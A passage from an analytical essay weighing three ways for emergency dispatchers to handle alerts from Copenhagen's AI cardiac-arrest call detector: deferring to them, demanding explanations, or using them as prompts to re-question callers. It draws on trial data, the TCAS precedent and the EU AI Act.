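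Nobody has measured *F* and *M* for Copenhagen, but an invented figure gives a sense of scale. Suppose recognising an arrest during the call saves one in twenty of the patients whose arrests the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. Following every alert would then mean 560 needless full responses (20 × 28) for each life saved. According to Blomberg and colleagues, following every alert throughout the trial would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. It would also have brought recognition forward by about 20 seconds in the arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. A service with vehicles to spare might accept that. In a city where patients already wait for ambulances, some of the 560 responses would delay help for somebody else who was dying.

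The comparison with drugs fails here. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts it for health outcomes but adds that many medical decisions also divide resources between people. A drug that fails mostly harms the patient who took it, whereas a false cardiac arrest alert can harm a stranger across the city. The rule can include that harm in *F*, but somebody has to put a value on it, and a dispatcher can't do that during a call.

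Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies believing an output but does not by itself justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but think this gap between belief and action gives reasons for fear. The cost rule partly closes the gap for a dispatcher, provided the service has settled the costs beforehand.

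### A rule of deference in aviation

Airline pilots already have to follow one automated alert without an explanation. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon one could collide with the airliner. If only seconds remain, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. The crew must comply at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite.

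On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone and covering two workstations, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took precedence. The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS over a controller, and must never manoeuvre against it, unless complying would endanger the aircraft.

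Several features make this deference reasonable. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and each manoeuvre is safe only if both crews comply. A pilot who stops to weigh the instruction therefore puts the other aircraft at risk too. TCAS also takes its own measurements of distance and altitude, which are more recent than the controller's radar picture, so its errors are largely independent of the controller's. A needless climb usually moves the aircraft only a few hundred feet, whereas a collision can kill everyone on both aircraft, so it makes sense to act even when a collision is very unlikely. Pilots practise the response in simulators. The instruction comes without a reason, but engineers know the logic behind it and have tested it on huge numbers of simulated encounters.

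A call classifier has few of these advantages. The Copenhagen software works from the same conversation as the dispatcher, a false response ties up an ambulance and a physician, and nobody can trace how the network reached its estimate. No second party relies on the dispatcher to comply, and dispatchers see too few alerts for their response to become routine.

The value of deciding in advance how to respond to an alert does carry over. At Überlingen each crew obeyed an authority that it had some reason to obey, and the combination was fatal. A service that wants its dispatchers to defer to alerts would at least have to decide what they should do when they get one, since the accounts of the Copenhagen protocol disagree on that.

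### What validation would have to show

Defenders of validation set a demanding standard. Holm quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors, who in 2021 called for "thorough and rigorous validation" in many populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. The Copenhagen detector does not meet this standard, because its trial showed no benefit to patients.

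That trial tested only alerts that dispatchers could ignore. Nobody has published a trial in which dispatchers had to act on every alert. The figure of 54 extra arrests comes from a calculation of what would have happened if they had, so the evidence for requiring dispatchers to follow alerts is weaker than the evidence for the software's accuracy.

High accuracy can also be misleading. Durán describes a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on some 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It was about 95% accurate. He argues that this accuracy did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal, because nothing else supports inferring a crime from a face. The Copenhagen software has more support, since blue lips and unconsciousness have a known connection with cardiac arrest. But physicians can vouch only for the general connection, and no one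 has checked whether each alert is based on it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) doubts that trial results carry over to new settings as well for models as for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but a model can fail if the next hospital uses a different camera or labels data differently. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Grote also finds computational reliabilism too vague to apply, because it sets no minimum accuracy and would count a model as reliable for being slightly better than a poor predecessor. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were among the commentators' most prominent worries.

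In Copenhagen, the software's sensitivity and specificity were almost the same on live calls in 2018 and 2019 as on recordings from 2014, which is a reassuring sign that its performance holds up over time. Those calls all came from the same region and emergency number, so we can't tell from them how well the software would work in another city. The figures would not automatically hold for a new version either. Hatherley points out that retraining a model on more data can make it less accurate, and that an update can disrupt users' sense of when to rely on it.

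### Unfamiliar callers and accents

The software reportedly missed more arrests when the caller spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect. Blomberg and colleagues recorded the caller's sex, relationship to the patient and access to the patient, but not language or accent, so their trial doesn't show how many more arrests the software missed in these calls.

This is a serious objection to taking the absence of an alert as reassurance, but it applies less to following an alert, because the software raises no alert when it misses an arrest. The case for following an alert depends on how often the software raises false alerts for such callers and how well the dispatcher understands those callers.

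Suppose the software caught only half of the arrests reported by callers with little Danish, and still flagged 2.6% of their other calls. The likelihood ratio of an alert would fall from 33 to 19. But dispatchers struggle with a language barrier too. If they also recognised only half of these arrests, their "no" would be weaker evidence against an arrest, and the probability of an arrest after a disagreement would be about 6%, slightly higher than for callers in general. If garbled transcripts also doubled the rate of false alerts, the probability would be about 3%. These figures again assume that the software and dispatchers make errors independently, which is doubtful when the same accent confuses both. A service could replace these guesses with data by counting true and false alerts separately for calls in other languages, although with so few arrests this might take years.

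Grote's last objection is that a model's average performance does not show that it is right about a particular patient, and a clinician who doesn't know what the model relied on can't easily tell when to override it. The cost rule answers this only partly, because it applies when dispatchers know nothing that sets a call apart from the other disagreements, and they often do know something. A dispatcher who can hear the patient talking in the background should ignore the alert, whatever its record. Even TCAS has similar exceptions, since pilots respond first to warnings of a stall or approaching ground. But most calls provide no such clear evidence, and a dispatcher with only a vague impression that the patient "sounds all right" can't tell whether the software has already taken into account the remarks behind that impression.

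## The case for explaining every alert

If an alert came with the words that set it off, the dispatcher could see which of the caller's remarks the software had relied on. People who want every alert explained believe the dispatcher could then weigh the alert as evidence instead of simply obeying or ignoring it.

The fullest versions of this argument concern the Copenhagen detector, and they come from overlapping groups. Two of the researchers behind the trial co-wrote both the assessment by Zicari and colleagues and the later study by Amann and colleagues. Hildt, who also took part in the assessment, compares the detector with three other medical tools in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Agreement among these three publications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had written them.

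### What the assessors recommended

Zicari and colleagues describe their work as a self-assessment. Outside experts carried it out with the ambulance service that owns the system, so it is not independent of that service. The team excluded the company, Corti, to avoid a conflict of interest and signed no confidentiality agreement, so they never saw the details of the model.

One of the ten ethical issues they list is that nobody can interpret the software's output, which they expect to cause trouble when the dispatcher and the software disagree. Nobody can tell which words triggered an alert or what value judgements went into the design, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one missed arrest. A dispatcher handling an alert needs to know which words triggered it. The value judgements matter more to the public and to the managers who decide how dispatchers should respond.

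The assessors first suggest that the opacity "may have contributed" to a lack of trust among dispatchers, but in their recommendations they write that the trial "showed an important lack of trust" which affected its outcome. The cautious wording is the right one because the trial did not measure trust.

Proponents of explaining every alert recommend giving dispatchers approximate reasons with a method such as SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They argue that dispatchers could then spot errors and notice if the software treated some groups of callers worse than others. A dispatcher might well spot an error during a call, but noticing unequal treatment requires comparing many calls, which is a job for whoever keeps the records.

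They suggest that the explanation might show telling words, the caller's tone of voice or the sound of breathing. The current classifier works from a transcript, so its explanations can show only the words. An explanation that cited the sound of the patient's gasps would be false unless the designers first restored the background sound to the classifier's input.

Another recommendation is to warn dispatchers when a call differs too much from the training data, for instance because the caller has a heavy dialect. The warning would not explain the alert, but it would help with the same decision, and dispatchers could read it at a glance.

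### Obeying or ignoring

Amann and colleagues developed their argument in four online workshops with 8 to 29 participants, where they considered how the system might develop with and without explanations. They did not test explained alerts on anyone.

Suppose the dispatcher and the software reach different conclusions. Because the software gives no reasons, the dispatcher can't compare them with their own and can only choose whether to comply. Amann and colleagues call this an "epistemic gap", a lack of the knowledge needed for an informed decision.

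Amann and colleagues then borrow a distinction from the German Data Ethics Committee. A decision is algorithm-based if a person makes it with support from a system, algorithm-driven if the system's output leaves the person little choice, and algorithm-determined if no person takes part. The ambulance service presents its detector as decision support. Amann and colleagues conclude that without explanations its use is closest to algorithm-driven, and that some products called decision support should not be called that.

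This describes what would happen if dispatchers relied on the alerts, which they apparently did not do in the trial. The Swedish trial supports the argument better. Dispatchers there could disagree with the model but apparently had a poor sense of when to do so. It is unknown whether giving them reasons would have improved their judgment.

Amann and colleagues also suggest that patients might do best if dispatchers usually followed the software and watched only for glaring errors. They base this on the software's higher sensitivity. But most alerts are false, so a dispatcher who followed them would mostly be responding to cardiac arrests that weren't happening.

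### Two ways to develop the detector

Amann and colleagues think that, without explanations, only excellent performance in high-quality randomised trials can justify wide use. The developers would have to show that the model works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities, because dispatchers would have no way to spot a wrong prediction. If the developers cannot show this, the software should detect speech it does not process well, notify the dispatcher and make no prediction. Dispatchers should also get a course on how the system works, what its accuracy figures mean in practice and how to deal with an alert. The developers should write this course while designing the trial, so that they can respond to dispatchers' criticism.

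A trial can show that alerts help patients only if dispatchers act on them, but dispatchers have no proof of that benefit before the trial. Amann and colleagues believe this is what went wrong in Copenhagen. It need not happen everywhere, since Swedish dispatchers usually followed their model before any trial had shown that it helped.

In the other scenario, the screen highlights the words or phrases that influenced the alert most. A dispatcher could see that a remark they dismissed early in the call has since become important, or that the software is relying on irrelevant remarks. Amann and colleagues hope this would combine the software's higher sensitivity with the dispatchers' lower false-alarm rate. LIME, a method that works on any model without access to its internals, could produce the highlighting, and more specialised methods might be possible if Corti cooperated.

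They attach conditions here too. Someone has to check that the method is sound and that the explanations are correct and useful. Dispatchers have to help design the display, train with it and understand it almost immediately. Clinical validation is still necessary, so explanations add to the developers' work without replacing any of it.

Amann and colleagues argue that if sound and intuitive explanations were readily available, there would be no valid reason to leave them out. Their case depends largely on that condition, and they admit that such explanations are hard to obtain for neural networks. They also advise against legally requiring explanations, because the need for them varies from tool to tool.

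### From a reason to a judgement

Suppose the alert about the gasping man arrives with "gasping" and "snoring" highlighted, and the highlighting is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what drove the model's output. The man may still only be asleep, but a dispatcher who let the remark about snoring pass may now think of agonal breathing and ask about it. The highlighting can also expose a mistake in the transcript. In an English call, for example, if the screen highlights "not breathing" and the caller actually said "now breathing", the dispatcher can discount the alert at once. The dispatcher can do the same if the caller was describing what happened to a different person, or last year.

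When the highlighting exposes a mistake, the dispatcher has information that the model lacks. Without that information, the explanation adds much less. If the model has weighed the words correctly, an alert with an estimate of 20% has a 20% chance of being true, whether "snoring" or "blue lips" produced it.

Models don't weigh everything correctly, so some explanations may still go with true alerts more often than others. For an explanation *E*, the odds change as follows:

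odds after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* | true alert) / P(*E* | false alert)

In the trial, when the dispatcher disagreed with the software and had not already sent a full response, 54 alerts were true and 1,519 were false, which puts the probability of an arrest at 3.4%. If the service wants a full response only when that probability is at least 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the highlighted words would have to be a little over three times as common in true alerts as in false ones to justify sending one. Neither Zicari and colleagues nor Amann and colleagues give such a ratio. The ambulance service could estimate it from its recordings, although the estimate would be rough with only 54 missed arrests.

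Dispatchers would more likely judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible. The software is useful because it detects arrests that dispatchers miss, and it may detect some of them from phrases that a dispatcher thinks unimportant. Seeing such a phrase highlighted could give the dispatcher a new reason to reject a correct alert. Hildt describes the opposite danger. Highlighting shows that a feature mattered to the model but not why, so clinicians fill in the reason from their own knowledge and may be more reassured than they should be. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make better decisions with explanations, because the argument from the epistemic gap does not establish this.

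Dispatchers need to know some things that are the same for every alert. Pierce and colleagues think accuracy is usually enough for today's patient, but they still insist on "semantic transparency", meaning that users know exactly what an output refers to. They cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. In Copenhagen, whether a call counted as a cardiac arrest depended on how the case turned out, so an alert can count as correct even if the patient is still talking when it appears and collapses before the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers who knew this would understand "possible cardiac arrest" differently, and they could learn it in one staff briefing.

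### Different tools, different uses

Hildt argues that the need for an explanation depends on the tool and on who is using it. During an emergency call, the explanation would have to appear instantly, and the dispatcher would have to be able to see right away whether it was plausible. A doctor who uses a model to detect early Alzheimer's disease has more time, but has to give the patient convincing reasons for a serious diagnosis.

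Her third tool sorts adults who may have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) into clear and complex cases. Its explanations help junior staff tell the two apart and help senior psychiatrists understand why a patient was sent to them. The last tool is a prototype that makes recommendations about moral dilemmas in treatment. Its developers trained it on 69 published cases, and in tests it agreed with ethicists 75% of the time. Hildt thinks a verdict of "morally wrong" without an explanation would be unacceptable, because users have to check whether the recommendation fits their own values.

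Unlike a moral recommendation, a cardiac arrest alert is either true or false, and the ambulance crew will usually find out which within minutes. During the call, a reason is therefore worth having only if it helps the dispatcher decide, so the case for explanation depends more on evidence in Copenhagen than it does for the moral prototype.

The Alzheimer's example also shows that explanations can be hard to verify. Researchers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four stages of dementia, and each was right more than 82% of the time. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may really have relied on different regions, or LIME's explanations may be wrong, and nobody knows which. A neurologist can go back to the scan and think about it, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line could not do anything comparable.

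Hildt notes that, in theory, dispatchers using an opaque tool under time pressure should have deferred to it too readily, but that the opposite happened. She considers the lack of explanations a plausible cause, though she points out that no study has investigated the reasons.

### Models that people can read

Some critics agree that users need reasons but reject explanations produced after the fact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in 2019. She argued that a second model built to explain an opaque one can only approximate it, because a model that matched the original on every input could replace it. Some of the explanations will therefore be wrong, and the user can't tell which. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score.

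The ADHD tool suggests that a model can be readable without losing accuracy. In preliminary tests, a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, was right about 85% of the time. The developers combined it with rules from national recommendations and from interviews with a clinician, and the combination scored about 94% and 95% in tests at a clinic. These figures may overstate the combined tool's advantage, because it can refer hard cases to a senior psychiatrist, while the tree has to answer yes or no.

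The ADHD tool also works with questionnaire and interview scores, which already mean something to a clinician. Raw audio, by contrast, is a long series of numbers that mean nothing individually. A telephone line typically carries 8,000 measurements of sound per second, so 75 seconds of a call amount to 600,000 numbers, and no short rule about individual numbers could pick out a gasp. A tool first has to convert the sound into words or named features, such as the length of the pauses between breaths, and the tools that do this best are themselves opaque neural networks.

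A compromise might be possible in Copenhagen because the speech recogniser and the classifier are separate. The service could keep the recogniser and replace the classifier with a points score for signs such as unconsciousness, abnormal breathing and blue lips. Dispatchers could then check each sign against what the caller said.

The score might detect fewer arrests than the neural network, though it is unknown how many fewer. A short list of signs would also resemble the questions dispatchers already ask, so it would probably find few of the arrests they miss. A longer list might find more but would be harder to read. Amann and colleagues report the objection that even simple types of model are readable only when they are small. No dispatcher could follow how the Swedish model's thousands of variables combine.

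### Answering for the outcome

Another argument for explanations concerns who gets the blame. According to Zicari and colleagues, the dispatcher is always ultimately liable and will have to justify ignoring an alert that proves true. Hildt considers it unfair to hold medical staff responsible for harm from decisions based on opaque output. On this view, a service should either explain its alerts to dispatchers or stop blaming them.

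The legal premise is less certain than it sounds. Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers usually don't need to explain their decisions to anyone, but also that dispatchers are likely to be legally liable. Both may be true, since nobody asks about a routine call but a bereaved family might ask for an explanation. Zicari and colleagues add that the hospital and the manufacturer could be liable too, and that an injured person would struggle to prove a defect without the manufacturer's confidential information. They did not analyse Danish law in depth, and they advise the service to consult local lawyers.

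Dispatchers can often justify overriding an alert without knowing anything about the model. "I asked again, and she told me he was sitting up and talking" is a good reason. Zicari and colleagues think dispatchers should learn how the model works and how it produces false alerts, so they can give a rationale. That knowledge would help mainly when the call itself gave no reason to override. The dispatcher's only honest justification would then be that most alerts are false, and the service should defend that because it chose the threshold.

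Explanations could even make a dispatcher's position worse. If a patient died after a dispatcher ignored an alert, a record that the screen had highlighted "gasping" and "snoring" would make the decision look careless, even if the same words had appeared in many false alerts. Dispatchers who expect this may follow alerts to protect themselves. Zicari and colleagues observe that accepting an alert can be easier than refusing it, and Hildt reports the same worry about doctors who follow an AI tool to avoid lawsuits.

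A clear protocol would protect dispatchers better. If the service told them to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing after every alert, and supported those who did, they would know what they were accountable for. Zicari and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to follow alerts, because ignoring true alerts leads to deaths. The service would then have to take responsibility for false alerts.

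### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes special duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that evaluate and classify emergency calls (Annex III, point 5(d)). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that transcribes live calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening emergencies. This assistant closely resembles the Copenhagen detector. Such a system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

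By contrast, the draft excludes a tool from point 5(d) if it only transcribes calls and picks out keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. A service could therefore show dispatchers the keywords without an alert and perhaps avoid the duties that come with alerts.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article refers to interpretation tools but does not require an explanation with every output, so a manufacturer could argue that training and published error rates are enough.

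Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

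Most of this does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a November legal note, gives the same new dates and states that they are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

| Provision | Whom it serves | When it applies |
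|---|---|---|
| Article 4, knowledge of AI | Staff who use AI systems | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Operators and the people their decisions affect | From 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products, such as some medical devices |
| Article 86, explanation of decisions | People whom a decision affects | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

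The doubt about Article 86 arises because the postponement doesn't change the article's date but delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The article's right to an explanation depends on those rules.

Copenhagen may have even longer to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in service when its rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly, and the detector has been in service since 2020. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The detector may also count as a medical device. Zicari and colleagues learned that it had no CE certification, the European mark of conformity, and expected it to need certification under the device rules that took effect in May 2021.

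In late 2026, Article 4 is therefore the only one of these provisions that clearly benefits a dispatcher. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July, it has only required them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### What the public is owed

Patients may deserve an explanation even if it would not have changed the dispatcher's decision. In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that decisions about people's health must not be arbitrary and therefore need justification. They accept that accuracy helps get the most benefit from scarce resources, but argue that a fair procedure also requires accountability, transparency and safeguards against bias. Their main example is the allocation of livers for transplant.

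Ambulances are scarce too, so if a false alert sends one to a man who has only fainted, somebody else may wait longer and never learn why. It is unclear whether Article 86 would help that person, since the decision was about another patient. The family of someone whose cardiac arrest went unnoticed might not get an explanation either. If the software raised no alert, the service could say that the dispatcher decided alone and that there was no output to explain.

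These people need different information than the dispatcher does. They would want to know how the service chose the threshold, how often the software fails for callers who speak little Danish, and what the dispatcher did after an alert. The service could publish most of this without explaining individual alerts. It could also tell callers that software is analysing their call, which Zicari and colleagues found was not apparent to them.

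People investigating a death would want to know what triggered the alert, or why none appeared, but they would have weeks to find out. They could compare the recording with the transcript and test which words had changed the estimate. A service could therefore store an explanation of every alert for later review, even if it decided not to show it to the dispatcher.

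## The case for using the alert as a prompt to check

A dispatcher who can't see why an alert appeared can still ask the caller another question about the patient's breathing, which takes seconds. In this third answer, the dispatcher uses the alert as a reason to gather new evidence, and doesn't have to obey it or judge the model's reasons for it. This can work with an opaque detector, and even with one that is usually wrong, because a false alert then leads to little more than an extra question. The main weakness is that the new evidence usually comes from the same caller.

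### Two accounts of the Copenhagen protocol

Amann and colleagues, like Zicari and colleagues, describe a protocol in which dispatchers ask again about consciousness and breathing. They add that dispatchers may then question the caller further, start CPR instructions or disregard the alert. Blomberg and colleagues mention no questions in their trial report. They describe a procedure in which dispatchers who heed an alert send the vehicles immediately.

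The two accounts are compatible if "heeding" an alert means believing it after hearing the caller's answers, but they conflict if taking the alert seriously is enough to require sending the vehicles at once. The trial protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, includes the two-question check, which it calls "No-No-Go", and a separate instruction for dispatchers who receive an alert. *Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2019), the protocol for a Copenhagen study of dispatcher training, describes the check. If the answer to both questions is no, the dispatcher sends help and starts CPR instructions without asking anything else.

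If dispatchers did repeat the questions, the Copenhagen trial already tested checking and found no significant benefit. But the trial report doesn't include how often they did so after an alert, so the check may have failed or dispatchers may have skipped it. Recordings of the 22 arrests they missed despite a visible alert could help show which happened.

### What a check is worth

When a dispatcher disagrees with an alert and has not already sent a full response, the probability of an arrest is about 3.4%, based on the trial's 54 missed arrests and 1,519 false alerts. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that the dispatcher repeats the questions and the answers point to an arrest in 90% of calls with an arrest and 5% of calls without one.

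Answers that point to an arrest would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the odds of 54 to 1,519 by 18 gives 972 to 1,519, a probability of 39%. Reassuring answers would lower the probability to about 1 in 270. The table shows the results for less accurate checks.

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity | Arrests found, out of 54 | Needless full responses | Probability of arrest after worrying answers | Probability of arrest after reassuring answers |
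|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 49 | 76 | 39% | 0.4% |
| 90% and 80% | 49 | 304 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% and 95% | 27 | 76 | 26% | 1.8% |

Checking also takes time. In the trial, dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after the alert, so the check might plausibly take 20 seconds. By the usual rule of thumb, that delay reduces the chance of survival for a patient in cardiac arrest by up to 4%. Missing the arrest reduces it far more. In a University of Southern Denmark registry study of over 21,000 Danish arrests, patients who received chest compressions from a bystander were more than twice as likely to survive as those whose treatment started later. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a missed arrest can halve the patient's chances.

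On these figures, delaying help for 49 patients by 20 seconds does about as much harm as missing four arrests, and checking misses another five. Compared with following every alert at once, checking therefore does about as much harm as missing nine more arrests, but it avoids 1,443 needless responses. Checking is the best of the three options if a miss is between about 2 and 150 times as bad as a needless response. Above that range it is better to follow every alert at once, and below it to ignore the alerts.

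A check with 50% sensitivity would narrow that range. Following the alert at once would then be better if a miss were more than about 50 times as bad. The checks would take little time in any case, since 1,573 of them at 20 seconds each add up to less than nine hours over the trial's sixteen months.

### Asking while the ambulance travels

The dispatcher can send an ambulance before questioning the caller and recall it if the answers are reassuring. Most false alerts in the trial concerned patients who received a full response anyway. Once the vehicles were on their way, a check could delay only the CPR instructions.

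This is close to normal practice in the Copenhagen region. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, describes a call handler working out whether a patient is in cardiac arrest while the ambulance is being sent. That judgement still matters because it also determines whether the dispatcher alerts nearby volunteers. Dispatchers in the region alerted them in only 57% of eligible cases.

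Sending an ambulance before asking would cause needless departures for the other 1,519 false alerts, about 28 for every arrest that an ambulance reached 20 seconds sooner. Most of those ambulances could turn back within half a minute. That is reasonable when several are free nearby. If only one is left, or if the nearest would have to abandon another urgent call, the dispatcher should ask first.

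Compressions are different because the caller has to give them and can't easily examine the patient at the same time. If the answers remain unclear, starting compressions can serve as a check, since a patient who doesn't need them will probably react. Someone deeply unconscious after an overdose may not react, so a lack of response doesn't prove that the heart has stopped.

The questioning also needs a limit, because the patient may die while the dispatcher keeps asking for a clear answer. *Protocol*, a plan for a study of simulation training for American 911 dispatchers, includes such a limit in its scoring. Trainees should stop asking about consciousness after at most two unclear answers, and about breathing after at most two answers that it is abnormal. They should then move promptly to the appropriate instructions. A service could apply the same limit to questions prompted by an alert.

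### When the caller gives the same wrong answer

The calculation above assumes that the check is as accurate in these calls as in any others. That is optimistic, because dispatchers had already missed the 54 arrests after hearing the callers' earlier answers, and whatever misled them then may mislead them again.

*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies and found that agonal breathing was the obstacle to recognising cardiac arrest that researchers mentioned most often. Callers described it as gasping, snoring or weak breathing, and callers and dispatchers often mistook it for normal breathing. If the relative in the Copenhagen example believes the man is breathing, asking "is he breathing?" again will probably get the same answer. The 50% sensitivity in the table may be more accurate for such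 calls.

The wording of the question can contribute to missed arrests. In its data tables for that review, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR, 2024) lists "is the victim breathing normally?" among the phrases linked to them. To answer it, a frightened layperson has to make a medical judgement. A dispatcher could instead ask the caller to watch the man's chest and say "now" at every breath. Long gaps would suggest gasping even if the caller still thought the breathing was normal.

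A caller's diagnosis can also mislead the dispatcher. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that dispatchers recognised arrests more slowly when callers named a condition instead of describing symptoms, especially if the condition was wrong. Callers described something like a seizure in between 4% and 12% of cardiac arrest calls. After an alert, a dispatcher who has been told "he's having a fit" should therefore ask what the caller can see.

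Other checks depend less on the caller's words. Copenhagen dispatchers have occasionally asked callers to hold the phone to the patient's mouth. Zicari and colleagues were told that this rarely helps, although agonal breathing is quite distinctive when it is audible. The sound would also give the dispatcher evidence that the software doesn't use. Live video is another option. IAED Journal's *Better run at longer life* reports that in a Copenhagen pilot, video changed the emergency response in 30% of the calls that used it. But a caller who is alone may have to stop compressions to hold the camera.

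If the caller's words mislead the software as well, no alert will prompt the dispatcher to check. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association and Corti on pilots in France and Italy, lists callers who fail to recognise agonal breathing or give wrong information among the difficulties with the data. Dispatchers therefore still need to ask good questions when there is no alert.

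A reassuring answer can also stop being true, since some patients collapse during the call. If the dispatcher stays on the line after an alert, a second check a minute later takes little time and may catch this.

### What dispatchers can know beforehand

A service can teach dispatchers in advance where the software tends to fail. For this purpose, a 2023 error analysis by Blomberg and colleagues compared the characteristics of calls with true and false predictions. Zicari and colleagues suggest a tool that tells dispatchers when to rely on the software, for example by showing a disclaimer in certain situations.

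If the caller is away from the patient or doesn't speak Danish, dispatchers should take even less reassurance from the absence of an alert, but they should still check any alert that appears.

The best check also depends on the caller's situation. In about one in ten of the arrests analysed in the trial, the caller was not at the patient's side. Repeating the questions to someone in another room would help little unless the caller first went to look. A caller driving to the patient can't do that, so the dispatcher needs to reach somebody at the scene. Little research has examined how best to handle these calls. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that 16 studies published since 2014 had excluded callers in a different location and none had examined them specifically.

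It is harder to write a simple rule about the caller's language. The Copenhagen speech recogniser looks for Danish words in whatever the caller says. Zicari and colleagues learned that the software still worked on many foreign-language calls and failed on others, for reasons nobody could explain. A rule to disregard alerts whenever the caller speaks English would discard some useful ones.

### When the software should abstain

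A warning on the individual call could be more precise. The software could also withhold its prediction when its estimate is uncertain or the call is unlike its training data.

An uncertain prediction and an unfamiliar call are different problems. A prediction may be uncertain even when the call is clear, because the symptoms are ambiguous. The model may also give a confident estimate for a call unlike any in its training data, because it has transcribed German speech as Danish words that happen to suggest a cardiac arrest. Making the model abstain whenever its estimate is near the threshold would catch the ambiguous call but miss the German one.

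Abstention helps only if the dispatcher can tell it apart from the absence of an alert on an analysed call. At the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the absence of an alert lowers the odds of an arrest by a factor of about 6.5 if the dispatcher knows the software is working. If a quarter of calls go unprocessed at random, as they did during the trial, and the dispatcher can't tell which, the factor is only about 2.7. A small "not analysed" sign would identify those calls without explaining the model.

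If the software suppresses alerts on unfamiliar calls, dispatchers lose its help where they may need it most, because they also struggle with poor lines and language barriers. Showing the alert with a warning would still prompt them to check. But the dispatchers in Sweden's MADLAD trial followed advice marked as low-confidence almost as often as advice marked as high-confidence, so a service would have to test whether its dispatchers used the warning.

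### Asking a second person

A dispatcher could also ask a colleague about the disagreement. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for medical diagnosis in 2022. A physician can proceed if the AI system agrees, but another physician gives an opinion if it disagrees. The rule saves effort because it requires a second person only for disputed cases. It also leaves the decision with people, who, unlike an opaque model, can discuss their reasons and answer for the outcome.

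Copenhagen's dispatch centre could handle the disagreements. The trial's figures imply about three to eight a day across the whole centre, depending on how they are counted. Physicians are already on site, and dispatchers sometimes put a call on hold to consult them. Blomberg and colleagues excluded calls from the trial if the alert appeared only after such a hold.

Other centres may have nobody free to ask. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 dispatchers in Oslo, who said they were often too busy to consult a colleague or the physician on call. The service had to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds, so the dispatchers felt pressure to keep calls short. The interviews were about stroke calls, where a decision can usually wait longer than in a cardiac arrest.

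Even if a colleague is free, a patient in cardiac arrest would lose roughly a tenth of their chance of survival during a minute on hold, and nobody would be questioning the caller in the meantime. A colleague who hears only the dispatcher's summary ("he's breathing, but the alarm went off") would also inherit any mistake in it. The rule of disagreement therefore doesn't work when there are only seconds to act and the dispatcher has to wait for the answer.

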